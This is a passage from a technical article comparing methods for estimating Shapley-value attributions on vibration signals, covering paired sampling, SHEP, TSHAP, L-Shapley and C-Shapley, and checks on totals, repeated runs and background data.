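| Unbiased KernelSHAP, with KernelSHAP or leverage-score probabilities | $(d\ln d/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ | $d$ | Total error below $\varepsilon$ |
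| Unbiased KernelSHAP, with the compromise distribution | $(d/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ | $d$ | Total error below $\varepsilon$ |
| Adalina | $(d/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ | $d$ | Total error below $\varepsilon$, and a mean squared error close to that of the best constant |

For 2,000 players, $d^2$ is four million numbers, which an ordinary computer can easily store. Memory is a more serious constraint with tens of thousands of players.

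Li and colleagues tested Adalina on tree models with 32 to 3,072 players. It performed consistently well on related ways of weighting coalitions, but unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate for the Shapley value itself. Unbiased KernelSHAP can subtract an amount proportional to the coalition's size, which removes more noise than subtracting a constant if the output tends to rise or fall steadily as players join.

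### A common source of error

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of these methods have errors of the same form. Each method uses, openly or implicitly, a simpler function $h$ as a stand-in for the coalition values. For player $i$, the leading part of the mean squared error is

$$\frac1m\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{\rho_i(S)}{q(S)}\bigl(v(S)-h(S)\bigr)\right]$$

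where $\rho_i(S)$ is the weight of coalition $S$ in the player's Shapley value and $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing it. In its simplest form, unbiased KernelSHAP uses $h=0$. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP use the best-fitting sum of fixed amounts, one per player. More flexible methods use polynomials or decision trees.

The two ways to improve accuracy without more evaluations are therefore to use a stand-in that follows the model more closely and to choose better sampling probabilities. Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses a first batch of samples to choose both the stand-in and the probabilities. It had a lower mean squared error than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

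The formula leaves out a remainder that matters when few coalitions are sampled. Under mild conditions, the remainder becomes small once $m$ is on the order of $d\ln d$ for OFA, $d\ln^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP and $d\ln^4 d$ for KernelSHAP. Ignoring constant factors, these come to about 15,000, 116,000 and 6.7 million coalitions for 2,000 players, but only 60, 180 and 1,600 for 20 patches. The analysis is therefore easier to apply to patches than to individual signal samples. These are sample sizes at which the proof works, so KernelSHAP may need fewer than 6.7 million coalitions.

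### Paired sampling

Many programs test the complement of each coalition they draw, which consists of all the other players. For permutation sampling, the equivalent is to follow each order with its reverse. The bearing recording shows why this can help. In the earlier table of weights, every coalition and its complement have opposite weights, so segment A's Shapley value depends only on the differences between them:

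$$\phi_A=\frac{0.9-0.1}{3}+\frac{0.3-0.2}{3}+\frac{0.8-0.1}{6}+\frac{0.3-0.2}{6}=0.433$$

The four terms compare ABC with the empty coalition, A with BC, AB with C, and AC with B. Anything that raises both outputs in a pair by the same amount cancels out.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that averaging over one order of the players and its reverse gives exact Shapley values if no interaction term involves more than two players. In any order, an interaction term goes entirely to whichever of its members joins last. A two-player term therefore goes to one player in the original order and to the other in the reverse, so the average correctly gives each of them half. For a three-player term, the first and last players get half each and the middle one gets nothing, although each should get a third.

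For the bearing recording, averaging over the order A, B, C and its reverse gives 0.45, 0.3 and 0.05, while the exact values are 0.433, 0.333 and 0.033. The 0.1 interaction term for all three segments causes all of the error. For a 2,000-sample signal with no interactions among three or more samples, one order and its reverse would give exact Shapley values from 4,000 coalition values. With 15 background signals, that takes about 60,000 evaluations, or 75 seconds at 800 a second. Paired KernelSHAP is exact under the same condition if the sampled coalitions are varied enough for the regression to have a unique solution.

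A user can test the condition by drawing a second order and its reverse. If the two sets of estimates differ, the model must contain larger interactions. A close match suggests that there are none but does not prove it. Some estimators instead use two fixed pairs of coalitions per player, which reduces computation, but their estimates do not converge to the exact values with more sampling.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends the result to models with larger interactions. The method adds a term to the KernelSHAP regression for each chosen set of interacting players. With paired sampling, ordinary KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also includes every pair, if both regressions have a unique solution. For 2,000 players, the larger regression would have about two million terms, while KernelSHAP has 2,000.

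The pattern continues at higher orders. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove that with paired sampling, a regression with interactions among up to three players also accounts for interactions among four. Such a regression has a manageable 1,350 terms for 20 patches but 1.3 billion for 2,000 samples. Their method, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to find the most important interactions and includes only those in the regression.

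The same paper compares the methods at about 100 coalition values per player. The table gives mean squared errors, which can be compared only within a column:

| Method | 16 image patches | 60 players, synthetic | 101 players, crime data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.00013 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.000026 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP, up to three players | 0.000038 | – | – |
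| RegressionMSR, a tree-based method | 0.000010 | 0.0000097 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.0000016 | 0.13 |

The image result is the most relevant to patches on a signal. Using 1,705 of the 65,536 coalition values, Leverage SHAP had less than a third of the error of permutation sampling, and the two tree-based methods had even lower error. The crime model is an ensemble of trees, which probably favours methods that fit trees. None of the comparisons uses a long signal.

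### When pairing makes estimates worse

Pairing uses two evaluations per draw, so it helps only if the complement provides enough new information. For the basic estimator of Li and colleagues, pairing lowers the mean squared error for the same number of evaluations exactly when

$$d\,D^*\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(S)\,v(N\setminus S)\right]+\sum_i\left(\phi_i-\bar\phi\right)^2>0$$

where $\bar\phi$ is an equal share of the total. The condition always holds when the outputs are positive, as probabilities are. It can fail for log-odds, which may be positive for a coalition and negative for its complement.

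For Adalina, the covariance between the two outputs replaces their average product, so pairing can increase the error even when the outputs are probabilities. Suppose a network returns 1 whenever one particular patch is present and 0 otherwise. The complement's output is always 1 minus the coalition's output, so the extra evaluation adds no information and pairing doubles Adalina's mean squared error.

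Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's error in large samples, but they compare equal numbers of pairs and single coalitions, so the pairs take twice as many evaluations. A user can compare paired and unpaired sampling on a few recordings by running each several times with the same number of evaluations and measuring how much the estimates vary.

### Why no fast method guarantees relative accuracy

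All the bounds on attributions so far concern additive error, such as a difference of at most 0.05 from the exact value. Relative error is the error as a fraction of the exact value. An estimate with a relative error of at most 10% must lie between 0.18 and 0.22 if the exact value is 0.2, and between 0.00018 and 0.00022 if it is 0.0002.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, prove that no polynomial-time sampling method can guarantee any fixed relative error below 100% for all classifiers, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution, which most computer scientists doubt. The result applies even to simple classifiers that return 1 if at least one condition on a list holds, where each condition requires one or two particular inputs to be on.

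A simpler version of the argument uses conditions that can also require inputs to be off. It starts with a classifier defined by a list of such conditions and adds one more input, $x$, that makes the output 1 whenever it is on. If the original list covers every combination of on and off inputs, $x$ never changes the output and its Shapley value is zero. Otherwise, its value is positive. A method with a relative error below 100% must return exactly zero in the first case and a positive number in the second. It could therefore be used to decide whether the list covers every combination, and a fast way to decide that would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

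This does not contradict the bounds for sampling, because the values that decide the question can be extremely small. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm if the vibration is strong in any of 20 patches, and that in the background data each patch is strong half the time, independently of the others. For a recording in which all 20 are strong, each patch has a Shapley value of

$$\frac{1}{20\times2^{20}}\approx 0.00000005$$

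A classifier that always raises the alarm gives each patch a value of exactly zero. An estimate of zero is accurate to within 0.05 in both cases but has a relative error of 100% in the first. Under the Hoeffding bound, an additive tolerance small enough to distinguish the two cases would require more than $10^{16}$ joining orders.

Additive accuracy is enough to find patches with large effects. For a patch with a value of at least 0.1, an additive error of 0.01 is a relative error of at most 10%. With 20 patches, the Hoeffding bound guarantees an additive error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability after about 2.7 million evaluations.

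Patches with similar Shapley values are harder to rank. Arenas and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, no fast method can always decide which of two inputs has the larger Shapley value. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value, the order of two patches is certain only when their estimates differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the order is certain for estimates of 0.30 and 0.15, but not for 0.30 and 0.25.

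## Using only a few coalitions per patch

Some methods choose in advance which coalitions to test for each patch. This keeps the amount of computation low and predictable, but more computing time does not bring the results closer to the exact Shapley values.

### Removing a patch and adding it alone

SHEP, the approximation that Chen and colleagues timed against permutation sampling, tests each patch in two situations. It removes the patch from the complete recording, adds the patch on its own to the background signals, and averages the two changes in output:

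$$\phi_i^{\text{SHEP}}=\tfrac12\left[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\right]$$

This method considers only the joining orders in which the patch comes first or last. With $d$ patches and $n$ background signals, it takes $(2d+1)n+1$ model evaluations, a number that grows linearly with the number of patches. For 20 patches and 15 background signals, that is 616 evaluations, which take less than a second at 800 evaluations per second. Exact enumeration would take 5.5 hours at the same rate.

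For the bearing recording with three segments, SHEP gives:

| Segment | Adding it | Removing it | SHEP | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.333 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.033 |
| **Total** | 0.3 | 1.4 | **0.85** | **0.8** |

Chen and colleagues use both situations because a well-trained classifier usually gives nearly all its probability to one class. In a Fault 2 recording from their simulated machine, inserting the power of C1 from a Fault 1 recording hardly changes the prediction as long as C2 is present. Removing patches one at a time therefore credits the presence of C2 but not the absence of C1. Adding patches to a Fault 1 background signal does credit that absence, because one of the added patches erases C1.

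The same thing happens when two segments carry the same evidence. In the earlier example, the model's output was 0.5 if it received A, B or both, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing one segment when both are present doesn't change the output, while adding one when both are absent raises it by 0.4. The average of these two effects is 0.2, which is each segment's exact Shapley value.

### The error when three or more patches interact

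The interaction terms show when SHEP is exact and how far off it can be:

1. When patch $i$ joins the empty coalition, only its own single-patch term appears, so adding it gives $w(\{i\})$.
2. When patch $i$ leaves the full coalition, every term that includes it disappears, so removing it gives the sum of all those terms.
3. The average contains the whole of the single-patch term and half of every other term that includes the patch.

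The exact Shapley value gives each member of a term with $|S|$ patches a share of $1/|S|$. The error is therefore

$$\phi_i^{\text{SHEP}}-\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\ge3}\left(\frac12-\frac1{|S|}\right)w(S)$$

SHEP is exact if no term involves more than two patches, the same condition that makes paired sampling exact. A larger term with $t$ patches counts $t/2$ times in the total, so a term for 20 patches would count ten times. In the bearing recording, the 0.1 term for all three segments counts 1.5 times, which accounts for the extra 0.05.

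Removal alone overcounts even more. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that recognises a study room. A book adds 3 to the model's output, and a book, a desk and a lamp together add another 2. Removing the book lowers the output by 5, but the book's Shapley value is 3.67. SHEP would give the book a value of 4.

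Overcounting can change which patches look important. Suppose a recording has 20 patches. Ten form a pattern that adds 0.6 only when complete, another adds 0.2 on its own, and the remaining nine have no effect.

| | Each patch in the pattern | The separate patch | Each patch without effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| SHEP | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
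| SHEP, with the excess subtracted equally | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.8 |

SHEP ranks every patch in the pattern above the separate patch, although the exact values rank them the other way round.

SHEP can also miss important patches. Suppose a network needs any two of three impacts to recognise a fault, and each impact has its own patch. Adding one impact to the background is not enough, and removing one from the complete recording leaves two, which is still enough. SHEP therefore gives all three patches zero, although each has a Shapley value of one-third of the total. This is a serious weakness for bearing recordings, where a network may need several impacts but not all of them.

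A user can detect some of these errors without running the model again, because SHEP already computes the outputs for the complete recording and the background. If the attributions do not add up to the difference between those outputs, the model must contain interactions among three or more patches. A correct total does not rule out such interactions, since positive and negative errors may cancel.

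Subtracting an equal share of the excess from every patch restores the correct total and never increases the total error. This correction always gives the exact values with three patches, but with more it can assign nonzero values to patches that have no effect, as the last row of the table shows. Running paired KernelSHAP on SHEP's coalitions, which are each single patch and its complement, gives the same correction.

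Permutation sampling with one order and its reverse needs almost the same number of coalition values as SHEP. Its attributions always add up to the correct total, but it would give 0.3 each to only two patches of the ten-patch pattern, the first and the last to join. SHEP gives 0.3 to all ten, which shows the whole pattern but exaggerates its effect. Sampling more orders would gradually spread the credit over all ten patches, while SHEP's error would remain.

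### How closely SHEP matches sampled Shapley values

Chen and colleagues tested SHEP on the simulated machine and two sets of real recordings. The public bearing dataset from Case Western Reserve University has 119 recordings for each of four conditions: healthy, inner-race fault, outer-race fault and ball fault. The private gearbox dataset has 76 recordings each for healthy, worn, pitted and cracked gears. Each recording has 2,000 samples, and the networks classified every real test recording correctly.

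The comparison used the cosine similarity between two lists of attributions, $p$ and $q$:

$$\frac{p\cdot q}{|p|\,|q|}$$

The similarity between two lists equals 1 if they are proportional. With the finest patches, most of SHEP's similarities to permutation sampling exceeded 0.8 on both the bearing and the gearbox data. Two simpler methods, which mask or rescale one patch at a time, scored considerably lower because they mainly capture features that are present.

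Two lists of attributions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 can still differ substantially. If we rescale one list to fit the other as closely as possible, the remaining difference is still 60% as large as the other list. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the overall size of the attributions, so it can't show that their total is too high. In the three-segment example, SHEP's similarity to the exact values is 0.9996, although its total is 6% too high.

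Some of the disagreement may come from the reference values, which Chen and colleagues estimated by permutation sampling with five joining orders instead of computing exact Shapley values. They could have computed exact values for the largest envelope patches, which leave only 12 players. Enumerating the 4,096 coalitions with 15 background signals would take 61,426 evaluations, or about 77 seconds per recording at 800 evaluations a second.

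The agreement improved as the patches grew, but the improvement can't be credited to SHEP alone. SHEP should become more accurate when large patches merge the members of an interaction, and it is always exact with only two players. The reference probably improved too, because the sampling program appears to use a minimum of about 2,000 coalition values, which is enough for about 45 orders and their reverses with 22 players.

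The times to explain one recording, in seconds, were:

| Domain | Finest patches, SHEP | Finest patches, permutation sampling | Largest patches, SHEP | Largest patches, permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 11.6 | 61.3 | 0.38 | 18.2 |
| Envelope | 2.4 | 23.4 | 0.23 | 18.5 |
| Time-frequency | 162 | 784 | 3.6 | 46.9 |
| Cyclic-spectral | 130 | 657 | 3.4 | 50.6 |

With the finest patches, SHEP was about five times as fast as the sampling program in three of the four domains, but permutation sampling with only one order and its reverse would take about as long as SHEP. The speed-ups were larger for coarse patches, probably because the sampling program tested extra coalition values.

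Chen and colleagues argue that SHEP makes real-time explanation feasible. The simulated recordings last 0.2 seconds, and even the fastest explanation took 0.23 seconds, so SHEP could not quite keep up with a continuous stream on the hardware tested, though it would be fast enough to explain an occasional alarm.

### One window against the rest of the signal

Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, apply the same formula to a window that slides along the signal. Each calculation has two players, the window $W$ and the rest of the signal $R$:

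$$\phi_W=\tfrac12\left[v(\{W,R\})-v(\{R\})+v(\{W\})-v(\varnothing)\right]$$

Le Nguyen and Ifrim rightly call this value exact, because two players can join a coalition in only two orders and no interaction can involve more than two players.

SHEP's value for a patch is exact in the same sense, if all the other patches count as one player. For segment A, it is 0.450, the value that exact enumeration gave earlier when B and C formed a single patch. The values for A, B and C are approximate when read as one explanation, because they come from three separate calculations: A against BC, B against AC and C against AB. The two values in each calculation add up to 0.8, but the values for A, B and C add up to 0.85.

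Like Sliding WindowSHAP, TSHAP spreads each window's value evenly over its samples and averages the results from overlapping windows. It uses the formula directly instead of running KernelSHAP, and it interpolates values for the window positions it skips.

Spreading the values can give credit to irrelevant samples next to an important stretch. To reduce this effect, Le Nguyen and Ifrim offer a second version called TSHAP ROI, for "regions of interest":

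1. Keep only the windows whose absolute value exceeds 10% of the largest.
2. Join consecutive windows that pass this test into one region.
3. Calculate a new two-player value for each region and spread it evenly over the region's samples.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested both versions on artificial signals of 200 samples, each containing two stretches of oscillation surrounded by silence. A hand-written program classified each signal by counting the cycles in each stretch and checking whether the two frequencies added up to more than 60. Inside each stretch, the correct attribution was the difference between that stretch's frequency and 30, and elsewhere it was zero.

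The table shows the results for 30 test signals, with another 30 as background data. Precision is the share of highlighted samples that were relevant and had the correct sign. Recall is the share of relevant samples that a method found.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP | 0.906 | 0.486 | 0.975 | 5.95 s |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 5.95 s |
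| Stationary WindowSHAP | 0.802 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 534 s |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.909 | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9.32 s |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 55.9 s |
| Permutation sampling, ten segments | 0.801 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 7.86 s |
| Removal only, ten segments | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.39 s |

TSHAP was about 90 times as fast as Stationary WindowSHAP, which took 534 seconds, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit of TSHAP's formula. Stationary WindowSHAP had only ten windows, so enumerating every coalition for all the test signals would take about 921,000 evaluations, or about 80 seconds at the speed implied by TSHAP's run. Permutation sampling with ten segments produced nearly identical scores to Stationary WindowSHAP in 7.86 seconds, so most of the 534 seconds probably came from the software.

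Removing one segment at a time scored as well as permutation sampling and took a twentieth of the time. The higher cosine similarities of TSHAP and Sliding WindowSHAP therefore seem to come from their overlapping windows, which depend less on where the boundaries fall. The test is also easy for a two-player method, because the output depends on only two stretches of the signal.

For regression, the program returned the sum of the two frequencies. With a reference output of 80, TSHAP had a cosine similarity of 0.941 and Sliding WindowSHAP had 0.944. TSHAP ROI again had the highest precision, at 0.968, with a recall of 0.810.

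Le Nguyen and Ifrim also explained MiniRocket classifiers on five real datasets. They set the 10% of samples with the strongest positive attributions to zero, separately did the same for the 10% with the strongest negative attributions, and measured the difference between the two resulting probabilities. A large difference in the expected direction means the attributions are faithful to the model. TSHAP had the highest average score, 0.213, followed by LIMESegment with 0.196 and Sliding WindowSHAP with 0.194. Permutation sampling scored 0.091 and random attributions 0.027.

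The averages hide large differences between datasets. TSHAP scored 0.424 on measurements of coffee but 0.059 on those of wine, below the 0.154 for random attributions. TSHAP ROI scored 0.338 on the wine data but 0.008 on Chinatown, a dataset with 24 time steps per series. The scores also depend on treating zeros as neutral, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim found was often wrong for classifiers of this kind. TSHAP's speed advantage is clearer. Both versions together took seven minutes, while Stationary WindowSHAP took more than five hours.

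### Coalitions of neighbouring patches

SHEP and TSHAP use the whole signal but test each patch only in the first and last positions of the joining order. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposes two methods that instead save computation by calculating Shapley values exactly within a small neighbourhood.

**L-Shapley** (L for "local") values each player using only the players within $k$ steps of it. It applies the ordinary Shapley formula to this neighbourhood and treats everything outside it as absent. It therefore divides an interaction term correctly if all the players involved are in the neighbourhood, and omits the term otherwise.

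With $k=1$, segment B's neighbourhood is the whole bearing recording, so B gets its exact value of 0.333. A's neighbourhood excludes C, so A loses its share of the three-segment term and gets 0.4 instead of 0.433. C gets zero for the same reason.

Calculating Shapley values for all $d$ players on a one-dimensional signal takes about $2^{2k}d$ coalition values. This number grows linearly with the length of the signal but exponentially with the width of the neighbourhood. With 40 patches of 5 milliseconds, a neighbourhood of two patches on each side reaches the previous and next impacts of Fault 1, which occur every 10 milliseconds. This takes 640 coalition values, or about 12 seconds with 15 background signals at 800 evaluations a second. With single samples as players, the neighbourhood would have to extend 100 samples on each side to reach the same impacts, which would make the calculation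 impossible again.

A neighbourhood that reaches the next impact may still be too small. Everything outside it takes background values, so a network that needs six impacts to recognise a fault may not respond to the two or three inside it.

**C-Shapley**, where C stands for "connected", reduces the cost further by considering only unbroken runs of neighbouring players. For a run of $u$ players that includes player $i$, it multiplies the change in output when $i$ joins the others by

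$$\frac{2}{u(u+1)(u+2)}$$

This is the probability that, in a random joining order, the rest of the run joins before $i$ and the two players bordering the run join after $i$. Players beyond those two do not affect the estimate. For 40 patches and $k=2$, C-Shapley needs about 340 coalition values instead of 640.

In the bearing recording, the absent segment B separates A from C, so when A joins C, C-Shapley treats A's marginal contribution as if A had joined the empty coalition. Both contributions are 0.2, so the shortcut causes no error. All three values are exact if the weights account for the smaller number of players bordering runs at the ends of the recording.

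The published formula uses, for every coalition, the weight for two bordering players. With $k=2$, these weights sum to about 0.64, so a patch that always adds 0.1 would be credited with only 0.064. Treating the edges of each neighbourhood as the ends of the signal avoids this.

Chen, Song and colleagues prove that L-Shapley is accurate if a player carries little information about anything outside its neighbourhood, whether or not the model's output is known and whichever other nearby players are known. If that information is at most $\varepsilon$, L-Shapley's average error over random inputs is at most $4\varepsilon$. C-Shapley's average error is at most $6\varepsilon$ if a player in a run also carries little information about players separated from that run.

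A bearing recording with regular impacts does not meet these conditions, because the timing of one impact helps to predict impacts far away. The methods might still work well on it, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The proof also covers attributions for the logarithm of the predicted probability under conditional replacement, while the experiments used baseline replacement.

Those experiments covered text and images, with four model evaluations per word or pixel. Chen, Song and colleagues masked the highest-ranked parts and measured how much the evidence for the predicted class fell. On film reviews, L-Shapley performed best. On questions classified by a recurrent network, C-Shapley clearly did best, while L-Shapley with one neighbour on each side, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling did poorly. The researchers suggest that this network relied on longer phrases, which C-Shapley could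 include because its allotted evaluations covered runs of up to four words. C-Shapley also did best on images of handwritten digits and animals. The researchers recommend their methods for time series too but did not test them on any.

ShapeX, which draws segments around learned patterns, also limits coalitions by position. To value a segment, it uses only coalitions whose segments all connect to it in time, directly or through other segments. Huang and colleagues report that the computation per segment then grows linearly with the number of segments.

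In the bearing recording, this would remove the case in which A joins C without B. Huang and colleagues average the remaining marginal contributions equally, so A would get (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5 instead of 0.433. They acknowledge that the restricted average only approximates the effect over all coalitions.

ShapeX was better than the next best method at finding the regions experts had marked in heartbeat recordings. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.723, compared with 0.660 for the other method, where 1 is perfect. Further tests showed that this result depended on how ShapeX learned patterns and formed segments from them, but they did not measure the effect of dropping coalitions. For a signal with few segments, a user can measure that effect by enumerating every coalition and comparing the results.

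## Reading patch values back onto the signal and checking them

An explanation with patches gives one number per patch, but a plot needs a height or colour at every sample. The simplest method copies each patch's value to all its samples. Suppose one patch has 10 samples and a Shapley value of 0.3, another has 100 samples and a value of 0.5, and the rest of the recording has no effect:

| | Each sample in the 10-sample patch | Each sample in the 100-sample patch | Total over all samples |
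|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the patch's value | 0.3 | 0.5 | 53 |
| Dividing it by the patch's length | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.8 |

Copying counts each patch once per sample, so the total grows from 0.8 to 53. Papadeas and colleagues preserve the total by giving each sample $i$ in patch $P$ an equal share:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\phi_P}{|P|}$$

On a spectrogram, the divisor is the number of pixels in the patch.

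Dividing also changes the ranking. Samples in the long patch rank first after copying because that patch has the larger total effect, but after dividing, each sample in the short patch has six times the value of one in the long patch. In a step plot of the divided values, the height of each step is the effect per sample and its area is the patch's total value.

Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing each segment's value by its length improved explanation scores in the vast majority of their tests. The gains were largest for ClaSP, binary, greedy Gaussian and information-gain segmentation, and for the EOG and Kepler datasets, where segment lengths were most uneven. When segments were equally long, the scores hardly changed, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Some of the gain may come from the test itself, which replaces a set share of the samples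 at each step and so favours a ranking by effect per sample.

Spreading a patch's value evenly over its samples is a plotting convention, and the calculation doesn't show how much each sample contributed. If a 10-sample impact produces the long patch's entire value of 0.5, the plot still shows 0.005 at each of the other 90 samples. Flat blocks with visible edges make this limit clear, while smoothing the plot would suggest detail that the calculation never produced. Sliding windows also suggest false detail. With 100-sample windows, averaging turns a single decisive sample into a triangle about 200 samples wide, because samples further away share fewer windows with it.

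### Three kinds of error

A correctly drawn map can still mislead, and the remedy depends on the cause.

**Estimation error** is the difference between the estimated and exact Shapley values for the same patches and background data. With a sampling method, more model evaluations reduce this error.

Grouping samples into patches loses information even when the patch values are exact. A patch's single value may hide two opposite effects within it, or a boundary may cut through a pattern. Only choosing different patches can reduce this loss.

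**A poorly chosen game** makes even exact Shapley values misleading. The game is the complete list of coalition values, which depends on the background data, the domain and the output that the user explains. Suppose the engineer uses a signal of zeros as the background for the bearing recording, and the classifier gives that signal a 0.95 probability of a fault. The recording scores 0.9, so the attributions must add up to −0.05, even though the classifier is confident that the bearing is faulty. More evaluations or smaller patches would not fix this.

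A user should choose the background before calculating anything. When checking the results, it makes sense to start with estimation error, because random variation could otherwise look like an effect of moving the patches or changing the background.

### Checking the total

The attributions should add up to the model's output for the complete recording minus its average output on the background data. Permutation sampling always satisfies this, because every joining order leads from the empty coalition to the full one. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* demonstration notes that the approximate values have the correct sum however few model evaluations the user allows. KernelSHAP constrains its regression to match this total, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) keeps that constraint in its unbiased version.

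For these estimators, a correct total is no evidence that the individual patch values are accurate. In the bearing recording, the single joining order C, B, A gives 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. These add up to exactly 0.8, the correct total, but A is too high by 0.267 and B is too low by 0.233. A wrong total would indicate a mistake in the program or the plot, such as mixing log-odds with probabilities or leaving out the stored phases.

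The total is a more informative check for methods that do not enforce it, such as SHEP and L-Shapley. With one neighbour on each side, L-Shapley's values for the three segments total 0.733 instead of 0.8.

### Repeating the run

Boetius and colleagues point out that a single run of an estimator doesn't show how much its results vary. The user can repeat the run with a different random seed but the same patches, background data and number of evaluations. If a patch's value changes sign or two important patches swap ranks, the estimates are too noisy to support a conclusion about those patches.

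Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from census data and divided the mean squared error into variance, which comes from differences between runs, and bias, which all runs share. Variance accounted for nearly all of the error, and they confirmed this on more predictions and two other datasets, so disagreement between runs is a good guide to KernelSHAP's error. The variance of their unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many coalitions.

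*shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, uses a stopping rule adapted from Covert and Lee:

$$\operatorname{median}_{r}\left(\frac{\max_j \mathrm{sd}(\hat\phi_{rj})}{\max_j\hat\phi_{rj}-\min_j\hat\phi_{rj}}\right)<t$$

For each recording $r$, the program divides the largest standard deviation of any player $j$ by the gap between the highest and lowest values. It stops when the median of this ratio over all the recordings is below $t$. It estimates the standard deviations by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the values from random selections of the coalitions already tested, so it doesn't need repeated runs.

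Covert and Lee suggest a threshold of 0.01. The highest and lowest patch values in the bearing recording differ by 0.4, so the largest standard deviation would have to be below 0.004. Permutation sampling would need about 3,500 joining orders to meet this threshold, compared with about 140 for a threshold of 0.05. A user who only wants to find the most important patches may not need the stricter threshold.

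Repeated runs can also give consistent but wrong results. SHEP tests the same coalitions every time, so it repeats the same error. Sampling runs may all miss a rare combination of patches that changes the output.

### Comparing with exact values on coarse patches

To find errors that all runs of the estimator share, the user can merge patches until 10 to 15 remain, calculate their exact Shapley values, and compare these with the estimator's values for the same merged patches and background signals. With 15 background signals and 800 evaluations a second, the exact calculation takes about ten minutes for 15 patches.

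Boetius and colleagues used Verified SHAP to obtain reference values for larger problems. They ran estimators 100 times and recorded the largest error for any player. This maximum error is a better measure than cosine similarity when every patch must be correct. If the average over many runs still differs clearly from the exact values, the estimator is biased or the code has a bug.

An estimator that passes with merged patches may still fail on the original ones, because merging removes interactions between patches. A second test can keep 12 neighbouring patches at their original size and merge the rest of the recording into one player. The 13 players form 8,192 coalitions, which take about two and a half minutes to evaluate at the same speed. This tests interactions between the original patches, but only in one part of the recording.

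### Moving and halving the patches

The next check is to shift every boundary by half a patch and recalculate the patch values. If a boundary had cut an impact in two, as in the earlier example, the shift would put the whole impact in one patch and could raise that patch's rank. If the highlighted region moves whenever the boundaries do, its exact position is not reliable.

Splitting every patch in half extends the earlier test for cancellation to the whole recording. The user can also compare each patch's value with the sum of its two halves' values, where a large difference shows that the two groupings divide interactions differently. Doubling the number of patches usually makes exact enumeration impractical, so this check needs an estimator that has passed the earlier checks.

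The versions may agree on a broad conclusion even when they differ on the exact patch. If all of them place most of the evidence in the second half of the recording, the engineer can report that.

The comparison should use the maps themselves as well as a score for their quality. In tests of *GroupSegment-SHAP* on electrical-load data, the faithfulness score stayed between 26.5 and 28.9 as the minimum segment length changed from 4 to 16 time steps. Despite these similar scores, the same stretches may not have ranked highest each time.

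### Changing the background data

The choice of background data can matter more than the choice of estimator or patches. Many programs use a signal of zeros as the background, on the assumption that zeros carry no information. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this assumption with ROCKET, a time-series classifier, on 49 two-class datasets. On 42 of them, the trained classifier was more than 95% confident about the class of an all-zero signal.

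They also ran TSHAP with five backgrounds on their hand-written classifier, for which they had defined the correct attributions. The table gives the average cosine similarity to those attributions, the classifier's average confidence in its prediction for the background signals, and the total time for 30 test signals.

| Background | Cosine similarity | Confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.174 | 1.00 | 0.06 s |
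| Average of the two class averages | 0.646 | 1.00 | 0.07 s |
| Average training signal | 0.708 | 0.99 | 0.06 s |
| All 30 training signals | 0.906 | 0.62 | 5.95 s |
| One signal on the decision boundary | 0.911 | 0.54 | 0.07 s |

Using the training data instead of zeros took about a hundred times as long, but the resulting map closely matched the correct attributions, while the map made with zeros had a slightly negative similarity to them. By comparison, switching from TSHAP to permutation sampling on ten segments lowered the similarity by only about 0.1.

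The zero background did badly because it compares each stretch with silence, while the correct attributions compare each stretch's frequency with 30. A stretch with a frequency of 20 should therefore count as evidence against the higher class, but compared with silence it can only raise the total. In a regression version of the test, Le Nguyen and Ifrim measured the correct attributions from zero instead, and the zero background reached a similarity of 0.922.

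For two-class problems, Le Nguyen and Ifrim recommend background data on which the model's average output is near 0.5, and for regression, near the value the user wants to compare with. This is easy to check because the average output is the value of the empty coalition. The single boundary signal did as well as the full training set in about one-eightieth of the time, but they could construct it because they knew the classifier's rule. On five real datasets, zeros and average signals all failed the condition, so Le Nguyen and Ifrim used the training data.

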